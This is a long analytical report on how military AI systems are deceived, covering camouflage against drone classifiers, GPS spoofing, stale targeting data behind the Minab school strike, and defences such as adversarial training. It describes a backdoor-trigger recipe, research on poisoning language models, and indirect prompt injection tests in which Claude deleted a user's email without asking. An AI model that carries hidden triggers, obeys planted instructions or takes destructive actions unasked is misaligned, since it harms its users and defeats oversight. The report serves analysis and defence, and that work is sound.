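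At a CSIS event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. She did not mention Russia, missiles or a test in that passage, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated her remark as official confirmation of why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) went further, claiming that Central Command had confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles.

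Moore's command runs experiments with such models, so her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some of them. It doesn't show that tyres have ever saved a bomber, and nobody has published a comparison of attacks on aircraft with and without tyres. Russia may not need such a comparison, because old tyres are cheap and even a small chance of saving a Tu-95, which it no longer builds, justifies using them.

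Russia has also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside real ones, and the silhouette of a submarine at a naval base. The War Zone infers that the outlines are meant to draw missiles away from real targets, but no public record seems to show a missile hitting one. A flat shape casts no shadow and looks wrong from the side, so it might fool a program that matches outlines from above but probably not one that compares several views. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that even an inflatable F-35 would not be enough. A convincing decoy must also imitate the signals a real aircraft emits and the activity around it.

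### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, Ukrainian social media channels published pictures of Russian military trucks with black and white stripes. The stripes resembled the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. A truck with a swirling pattern appeared soon afterwards, according to the US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

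Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with Hornets, American-made drones that cost roughly $5,000 each. A Hornet's operator reportedly chooses an object, which software may already have flagged, and the drone steers itself into it.

Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said patterns missing from the training images would certainly affect a detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin described the stripes as a deliberate distribution shift, though he thought any one design would be useful only briefly.

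Ukrainian experts were more sceptical. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* repeats an argument that dazzle was meant to mislead optical rangefinders about large, distant ships and makes almost no sense against machine vision. The historical point is fair, but stripes can confuse a classifier for a reason unrelated to rangefinders. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* quotes a better objection from Defence Express, a Ukrainian military technology publication, that the paint would hardly affect a human operator, who might not even see it through a thermal camera.

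Both sides could be right about different steps of the attack. Stripes might stop the software from flagging a truck, so that an operator watching several drones never looks at it. Once the operator has selected the truck, the software only has to follow it from frame to frame, and bold stripes might make that easier. They also make the truck more conspicuous to people. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes and that Ukraine was adapting to the new camouflage, but would give no specifics.

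No public count shows how often the stripes have defeated a drone. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg, but most of May had passed before the pictures appeared, and the figure doesn't separate painted vehicles from unpainted ones. Published videos wouldn't show how often the stripes work either, because Ukraine has little reason to release footage of a drone flying past a truck without detecting it.

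### Wooden launchers and foam drones

Decoys have a better record. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of its American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drones relayed the replicas' positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys. The count came from a Ukrainian official, who had reason to make the decoys sound effective. As far as anyone has reported, the replicas deceived people watching drone video, not a classifier.

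Since 2024, Russia has mixed its armed Shahed drones with unarmed decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, a ball-shaped reflector that makes a small drone look larger on radar. Such decoys have reportedly made up half of some swarms. A 2026 War on the Rocks essay gives prices for these and other decoys, and for the weapons they are meant to draw.

| Decoy | Price of decoy | Weapon it draws | Price of weapon |
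|---|---|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya | Under $10,000 | Western surface-to-air missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
| Gerbera or Parodiya | Under $10,000 | Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile | About $217,000 |
| Inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Small attack drone | $400, without special sensor or explosive |

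Whether a decoy is worth its price depends on what the defender fires at it. If a $10,000 Gerbera draws a $500,000 missile, the defender spends 50 times as much as the attacker, but if it draws a Sting interceptor costing about $2,500, the attacker spends four times as much as the defender. Ukraine has largely solved its cost problem by making interceptors cheap, rather than by improving its radars' ability to distinguish foam decoys from armed drones.

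An inflatable tank may be worth having if it saves a real tank, even though it can't pay for itself by using up $400 drones. Suppose a $10,000 decoy draws an attack that would have had a one in ten chance of destroying a $3 million vehicle. The decoy saves $300,000 on average, so the price of the drone makes little difference to the calculation.

### False satellite signals

Many drones and missiles navigate by satellite. A receiver calculates its position from the time that signals from at least four satellites take to arrive. A jammer drowns out these signals, so the receiver usually loses its position and can report that it has. Spoofing, in which an attacker sends slightly stronger imitation signals with altered timing, is harder to notice. A delay of one millionth of a second makes a satellite seem 300 metres further away, and by adjusting several delays the attacker can move the receiver's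 calculated position almost anywhere. The encrypted signals that some military receivers use are much harder to imitate.

The best public evidence comes from ships, because they broadcast their positions to avoid collisions and outsiders can see the errors. In June 2017, at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported positions at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, later counted 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing, affecting 1,311 civilian ships, in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria. Many civilian drones have built-in rules against flying near airports, so analysts suspected that the false position was meant to ground drones. If so, the drones' software would have been following its rules correctly on a false input. There is no comparable count for missiles and military drones, which don't publish their positions.

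Jamming and spoofing have pushed drone makers towards cameras. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes drones that correct their course by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and use their own software to find the target after losing contact with the operator. One expert in the article says electronic warfare cannot, in a certain sense, confuse such a drone. That is true of attacks on its radio, but the enemy can now try to deceive its camera.

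Paint and jamming also work better together. Zebra stripes may not fool an operator, but jamming may cut the operator off before the drone has a target. The objection that stripes don't fool people therefore applies only while the video link works. Hornets communicate through Starlink satellites, which makes the link harder to break, so stripes may be less useful against them than against a drone that has to search without an operator.

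### New pattern, new training

Humphreys expects a cycle in which Russia paints its trucks, Ukraine retrains its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia changes the paint. Which side stays ahead depends largely on how quickly Russia can repaint and Ukraine can retrain.

Suppose Russia repaints its trucks at a steady rate over four weeks, and the new pattern fools Ukraine's software until Ukraine retrains it. If retraining takes six months, the whole fleet is protected for about five months. If retraining takes a week, only a quarter of the trucks have the new pattern when it stops working.

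Moore used a six-month delay to illustrate the problem at CSIS. By the time the developers had dealt with tyres, she said, the enemy would have put something else on the wings. Gregory Allen, the host, cited a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine and thinks models must change every week because Russian tactics do. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing it takes hours, but that noticing the attack depends partly on luck. Striped trucks are easy to notice, and pictures of them spread widely on Telegram within days, but a truck that software misses because of an inconspicuous pattern may leave no trace in the data.

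For a large fleet, retraining the algorithm probably costs less than repainting the trucks. At $100 a truck for paint and labour, a new pattern on 5,000 trucks costs $500,000, while retraining costs about the same for 50 striped trucks as for 5,000. Developers can also draw stripes on their existing pictures instead of waiting for thousands of new ones, so Humphreys may overstate the work that retraining takes.

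Russia could make retraining harder, at little extra cost, by painting every truck differently. The software would then have to recognise trucks in any paint instead of learning one more pattern. If retraining achieved that, no stripes would work, but it may not stop every variation. KataGo's hardened version still lost to a slightly different form of the ring trick. Each retrained model also needs new tests.

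In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Breaking Defense article, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University recommended that developers act before the enemy does by constantly changing a model, so that the enemy can't study a fixed one. This is sound advice against an enemy who computes patterns to fool a particular model, but it would help less against tyres, which weren't designed with any particular model in mind.

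### Deceiving the whole chain

The War on the Rocks essay argues for deceiving more than a single sensor. In January 2025, from a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, its author made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check. Their response revealed that the Russians held the trench and were listening.

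The essay proposes coordinating such tricks from small units up to whole corps, so that the enemy's sensors, classification software and commanders all receive the same false story. Coordination matters because paint that fools a camera does nothing to a radar, and an army that compares the two may notice the difference. Decoys would therefore have to give off suitable heat and radio signals as well as look right, which makes them more expensive.

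The author runs a company that makes decoys, and so has a commercial interest in them, but acknowledges the limits of the evidence. At Pokrovsk, soldiers rather than software reacted to a radio call, and the author describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". The author also expects any advantage to be short, because an enemy who has confirmed that a signal is fake can train software to recognise it.

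Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026, and its commander called deception a key factor. But his forces also struck Russian drone crews and, by the corps' account, helped to suppress around 20,000 drones, so nobody can say how much the deception contributed. No public evidence shows how Russian software responded to it.

### A wasted munition or a redirected one

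Disguising a military vehicle can cause a drone to hit a civilian one instead. Suppose a Ukrainian drone loses contact with its operator on the way to a road that soldiers and civilians share, as they do in Russian-held Ukraine. Its software would normally give a military truck a score of 0.9 and a civilian lorry 0.5, but stripes on the truck cut its score to 0.4. If the software attacks only objects that score above 0.8, it finds no target and the drone is wasted. But if it flies towards whatever most closely matches its stored pictures, as an expert told UNN such drones do, it hits the lorry.

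Retraining can add to this danger. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. Colour and markings help to distinguish the two, but a model retrained to ignore paint, so that stripes no longer cause errors, makes less use of those differences.

Deceivers choose where to put a physical decoy, which gives them some control over where the missile lands. A missile that hits a bomber painted on empty concrete harms nobody, but a wooden launcher beside a block of flats may draw the missile to the flats. A spoofer has less control. A spoofer who shifts a weapon's calculated position by 500 metres without knowing its intended target can't know what it might hit instead. Steering the weapon onto a particular building is much harder than making it miss, because the spoofer would have to know its course and control its false position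 all the way there.

Nobody seems to have documented a case of an army deliberately fooling an enemy weapon's recognition software into targeting civilians, but an army could do this by accident, without any skill. Investigators examining a burnt-out lorry would struggle to tell whether stripes on another lorry had caused the strike or the software had made a mistake on its own.

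## How do false or stale data mislead systems that help choose targets?

Paint and false satellite signals can deceive a weapon's own sensors. A decision-support system also draws on databases, old reports and other written sources, so it can misidentify a school as a naval base even if every camera works. An enemy may have planted the false information, or the information may be out of date.

### From many reports to one list

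*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how analysts might use such a system. The analysts ask for the most important targets in an area, and the system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed soldiers nearby. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. If a target is about to move, an analyst can ask for ways to strike it with forces already in the area, but the new option may involve a bigger blast and more risk to civilians.

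Maven uses more than 150 data inputs to help choose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Software that combines sources must first match reports about the same place and then weigh them. One standard method starts with the odds that a site is military and multiplies them as each report comes in. Suppose one walled compound in ten is military, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a database entry marking a compound as military is five times as likely if the compound is military as if it isn't. One such entry raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Three independent entries raise them to 125 to 9, or about 93%. But if two of the three are copies of the first, the probability should still be 36%, and software that counts them separately will give 93%.

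The mistake also affects the ranking. If the software multiplies the probability by the target's importance on a scale of one to ten, a compound of importance 8 scores about 7.5. A radar of importance 9 that is 70% likely, based on a recent photograph, scores 6.3 and ranks below it. Without the copies, the compound would score 2.9. Maven's formula isn't public and may be quite different, but any method of combining evidence will produce errors if it counts copies as confirmation.

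A false entry can also disable the check that should catch it, the estimate of civilian harm, because that estimate depends on records of what the nearby buildings are. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the error makes the school a target and removes the children from the estimate.

### Where bad data get in

The damage from false data depends on where it enters the system. An error in the training data can affect every site the model assesses, and developers usually have to retrain the model to remove it. An error in a stored record affects one site, but it can last for decades if nobody has reason to recheck it. Live feeds, such as radar tracks, go out of date within seconds, so an enemy has to keep spoofing them.

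Documents, web pages and social media posts are the easiest data for an enemy to tamper with, because anyone can write them without access to a military computer. Homeland Security News Wire notes that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. AI also makes it cheap to produce forged documents and synthetic images in large numbers. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, an enemy could certainly write misleading social media posts, but could not easily fake a conversation between its commanders on a channel it didn't know was tapped.

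### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The crudest form of data poisoning is to mislabel training data so that a model becomes less accurate. The model's developers would probably notice the lower accuracy in testing. A hidden trigger is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a particular signal appears in its input.

Suppose an attacker slips 50 pictures into a training set of 10,000, each showing a rocket launcher with a yellow square on its roof and labelled "lorry". The model may learn that anything with a yellow square is a lorry. Testers whose pictures contain no yellow squares will not detect this, and the enemy can later paint squares on its launchers. The attacker creates this weakness rather than exploiting one that training left by accident, as an adversarial patch does. The square can therefore be large and plain, so distance and dirt matter less than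 they do for a finely computed pattern.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways call a model with such a trigger a sleeper agent, and warn that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures. In the worst case they describe, the trigger makes the system target allied forces.

An experiment on language models suggests that poisoning may take surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They added training documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Larger models were therefore no safer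 in this test, even though the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training text, about 0.00016% for the largest.

The result is a limited guide to targeting. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, whereas an attacker would want a plausible wrong answer about a particular kind of building. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. And the attacker has to get the documents into the training data, which is feasible for a model that learns from the public web but much harder for a military detector trained on images that government contractors label. Maven's commercial language model is therefore probably easier to poison than its detectors.

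### Instructions hidden in a document

An attacker who can't alter a model's training data can still alter what the model reads in use. A planted instruction, or indirect prompt injection, is text in a document that tells a language model to do something its user did not ask for. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process.

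Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise the files on a captured phone. One file contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to leave a certain warehouse out of the summary. If the model followed it, the analyst would see a well-written summary with nothing obviously missing.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of this kind of attack on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, the planted instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. Anthropic chose the test cases itself, but it had no reason to exaggerate these rates. It has since reported much lower rates for newer models.

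Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the Claude model inside Maven, which reads different material and may have other safeguards. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still repeat false information planted in a document. For example, an enemy who wants to protect a warehouse can write a document that calls it a clinic, and a model working as intended could include that claim in its summary.

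### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts used fragments to identify the missile as a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of what went wrong rely on satellite images and anonymous officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times investigation, which other outlets credit to Bloomberg. Many later articles repeat it, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

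Counts of the dead also differ. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March. A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not call this a final count. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nobody seems to have explained why the counts differ.

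The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound, and it was still less than 100 yards from a naval base. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times found that by 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school had a website and used social media.

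American databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out problems with the project in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

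They may have had little reason to look closely. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy was historically not a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

Old satellite images are another partial explanation. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from early 2019 should have shown the painted walls and the pitch that were there in 2018. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or the buildings were visible and nobody recognised a school. If nobody recognised it, newer images might not have helped, because people who expect a naval facility may mistake a school for one.

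### Too many targets and a check nobody made

In late February, the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming first attack on Iran, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. They said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike. Officials said confidence in this site's classification stayed high at each stage.

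The same officials said some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, nobody was checking the data, because the staff thought the software was doing it and the company thought the government was.

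Two other checks might have caught the error. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and officials were unsure whether one would have revealed the problem. The military can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told reporters it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone did it.

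Checking every target would have been slow but possible. If someone spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, looking at recent images and searching the web for the address, the work would take 500 hours. At ten hours a day, one person could finish it in 50 days and ten people could finish it in five.

### Were people or the software to blame?

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had failed to update the data they gave to Maven, according to Military Times. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to coordinates that someone gave them. If so, the strike did not happen because recognition software misidentified the school as a base. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He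 also described targeting as a neglected profession and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further in an October interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He said that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, though he advised waiting for the final report. Palantir has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the evidence that staff relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials, who may have their own reasons to put some of the blame on the software.

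The known facts support a middle position. Both the wrong classification and the problem of stale records predate Maven. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The hours Maven saved are also very short compared with the seven years in which nobody acted on the analyst's note.

Maven probably mattered more because it made a very long target list practical. CSIS estimates that American forces hit ten times as many targets as they could have without it, so the same staff would have had about a tenth as long to check each one. A shorter list might also have left out a minor naval site.

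The language model's role is less certain. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets and also drafted legal justifications for the strikes. A justification drafted from the same wrong entry would have made the target look better supported without adding any evidence. No public source shows that this happened with the school.

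Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No evidence contradicts him, and Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the strike. But a human decision does little to rule out bad data as a cause, because the people who approved the strike apparently believed the information in the database.

### An inquiry still unpublished

By early March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, two American officials told The Intercept. A fuller inquiry began that month, and by September officials described it as nearly complete. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

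Jason Crow, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 October to ask when the report would be published. Two days later, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon and the war, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. The report may therefore still come out. In late November, Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) cited legal scholars who said the United States had still not acknowledged the strike.

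Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has said how many they missed. The functions could have helped in Minab only if they searched the separate system that held the analyst's note, or public sources such as the school's website. Some targeting experts want to compare targets automatically with services like Google Maps, which would at least be independent of the old database.

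### The ship with the wrong cargo

That same spring, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources, and all other accounts rely on its report.

Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

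Commanders believed a report that looked like any other but whose contents came from a chatbot, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered where its contents came from. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

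CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, or what the ship was really carrying. A former official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so it may not matter much which kind the analyst used. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

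One source said the report "almost started a war". A boarding would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but war would have required China to respond with force and the United States to respond in turn. The sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them. They did not say how many errors there had been, so it is impossible to tell how common they are.

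### How a doubt disappears

A report can easily lose its qualifications each time someone shortens or reformats it. Suppose a source thinks there is a 40% chance that some metal tubes on a ship's manifest are for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A chatbot's summary calls the tubes "consistent with" a nuclear programme, a description that also fits many tubes for oil wells. The next document lists the ship's cargo as nuclear components. Nobody told an outright lie before that document, but the commander reads a 40% chance as a fact.

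If each person or program that handles a report has an 80% chance of keeping a warning about its data, the warning survives three steps about half the time (0.8³ = 51%) and six steps about a quarter of the time. AI makes it easy to add steps. It also writes fluent, correctly formatted prose even when the evidence is poor, so readers may miss a clue they had before chatbots, when a clumsy or half-finished report suggested that someone had rushed it.

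CNN's account doesn't show whether the original intelligence about the ship included any doubt, because the chatbot may have invented the claim. At Minab, there was a doubt, but it was never recorded in the relevant entry.

News coverage of the ship may show the same process on a small scale. Homeland Security News Wire writes that analysts believed the components were going to Iran. An AFP report in The Straits Times says that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The first article may have had another source, but Iran is also the destination a reader would naturally assume during an Iran war.

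### Could an enemy's false record travel the same way?

Nobody has reported enemy deception in either case. American intelligence had itself classified the Minab site, and the classification had gone out of date. The error about the ship came from an American analyst's chatbot. Both cases are still relevant to deception because they show what can happen to a false claim once it is inside the system.

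At Minab, a wrong entry passed from a database through Maven and several human reviews to a missile strike. An entry falsified by an enemy would have looked the same to everyone who saw it after it entered the database. But the enemy would first have to break into a classified database or deceive the people who fill it, and the strike doesn't show how hard that is. The old entry had also once been correct, so analysts who checked it when it was new would have found a real military compound. A forgery would lack that history, and analysts might look harder at a new claim that nothing else supported.

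An enemy could get much of the benefit of false data without forging any. It could put rocket launchers in a shed, let satellites photograph them and move them out at night. The analyst's record would be accurate the day it was made, but a missile might hit an empty shed months later. The trick works for longer when the other side is slow to update its database.

False records could also protect real targets. If Maven rejected any site that a public map marked as a school, an enemy could mark its barracks as schools. Reviewers who found several such cases might start to ignore the marking, which would put real schools in more danger. It is therefore safer to have a person recheck a marked site than to reject it automatically.

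The ship incident shows that a false claim can set aircraft in motion without hacking. An enemy could try to cause a similar error by publishing a forged manifest, but it would have to guess which ship an analyst would ask about. Forging manifests for many ships would improve its chances.

The late check stopped the boarding because it showed that the claim came from a chatbot's mistake. If the chatbot had accurately repeated a forged manifest, officials who traced the claim would have found a document that supported it. They would then have had to find out who wrote the document and whether any independent source confirmed it, while the aircraft were already on their way. Staff approving a thousand missile strikes also have much less time to check each one than officials have while forces prepare to board a ship.

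Neither case shows how often such errors happen, or whether software makes them more often than people do. Human misidentification led to the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians in August 2021. The public learned of Minab because many children died, and of the ship because four people talked to CNN. If a planted document had caused a system to leave a real missile battery off its list, there would have been no strike to investigate, and the analysts might never have learned about the battery.

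## Can defences and testing make these systems dependable?

Nobody can read through a learned model's internal numbers and remove the mistakes, as an army can do with the entries in a stale database. Developers instead try to harden the model against deception, and testers try to find out how often it still fails.

### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, a model learns from deliberately misleading images. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer for the altered image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with putting this into mathematical form. Training looks for the model with the lowest average, over all the training images x, of

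max error(x + d), with no value in d larger than ε

where d is the attacker's change and ε limits how far it can alter any one value. A colour image has three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and the usual test lets the attacker change each by up to 8.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones on public collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten categories, such as trucks and birds. CIFAR-100 has similar pictures in 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000. On ImageNet, the attacker could change each pixel value by no more than 4.

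| Collection | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The gain is large, because a strong attack of this kind defeats an ordinary model almost every time. But the most robust ImageNet model still gets 38% of attacked pictures wrong, and on unaltered pictures it makes more than twice as many errors as the best ordinary model. Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary models have better designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared models with the same or similar designs, the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures from hardening was 7.6 percentage points instead of 12 on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 instead of 17.9 on ImageNet.

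Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. If an attack always defeats the ordinary model, the hardened CIFAR-10 model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of the images are attacks. For ImageNet, the figure is about 16%. Hardening could easily make software that searches large areas worse on average, because hardly any object there carries a computed pattern. This calculation treats all errors alike, but an enemy would put its patterns on the vehicles it most wanted to hide.

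Robust accuracy also covers only the changes that the test allows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which shifting or rotating a picture fooled leading models, and others in which changing only the hue and saturation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. A patch changes a few pixels by far more than 8. Developers can also train on patches or painted trucks, and this can work, but only if they know about the trick first. For example, RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining on images with corner reflectors.

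### Attackers who know about the defence

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector for suspicious inputs. Many computed patches look like dense static, so in 2023 Bunzel and two colleagues proposed searching for regions of high entropy, where the pixels vary irregularly. Such a detector might catch a garish patch on a roof, but it would probably miss the Fraunhofer camouflage, which has flat areas in a few colours.

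Because attacks are rare, false alarms are a problem for any detector. If ten images in 10,000 are attacks, a detector that flags 95% of attacks and 1% of ordinary images produces about 110 warnings, of which 100 are false. Operators may soon ignore the warnings. Even a correct warning doesn't identify the object, so a person has to look at the image, which isn't possible if a drone has lost contact with its operator.

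A more serious weakness is that an attacker can search for a pattern that lowers the classifier's score without triggering the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors with such attacks in 2017.

Some defences of the classifier itself fail for a related reason. They make the score almost constant around each image, so an attacker can't calculate which way to change the pixels, but they leave the boundary between "tank" and "no tank" as close to the image as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by calculating the change on another model, or by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that help. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to attack them.

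The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. *Auto-ART* reports that the models' developers had often overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, so they should be much less exaggerated. They are still upper limits, because a model that withstands these four attacks may fail against a different one.

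### A guarantee that covers one pixel

A mathematical proof would guarantee that a model resists every attack of the kind the proof covers, including future ones. One well-known way to get such a guarantee is randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies look much the same as before, so the counts for each answer hardly change.

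Suppose the model gives the most common answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies. Then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the reported answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is therefore about 1.16.

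The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16, spread evenly, alters each value by 1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 7,500 values. If it changes each by 0.5, its size is √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43, which is 37 times the limit of 1.16. When each value changes by 0.5, the guarantee covers one altered pixel (size 0.87) but not two (1.22).

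Stronger noise gives a larger R, but to cover that patch at the same p, σ would have to be almost 19 times the difference between black and white, and no model could recognise anything through that much noise. The method is also slow. To be 95% sure that p is at least 0.99, the program has to classify about 300 noisy copies and get the same answer every time, which for video at 30 frames a second means 9,000 classifications a second. The proof also shows only that the answer won't change, so it can hold even when the model mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle.

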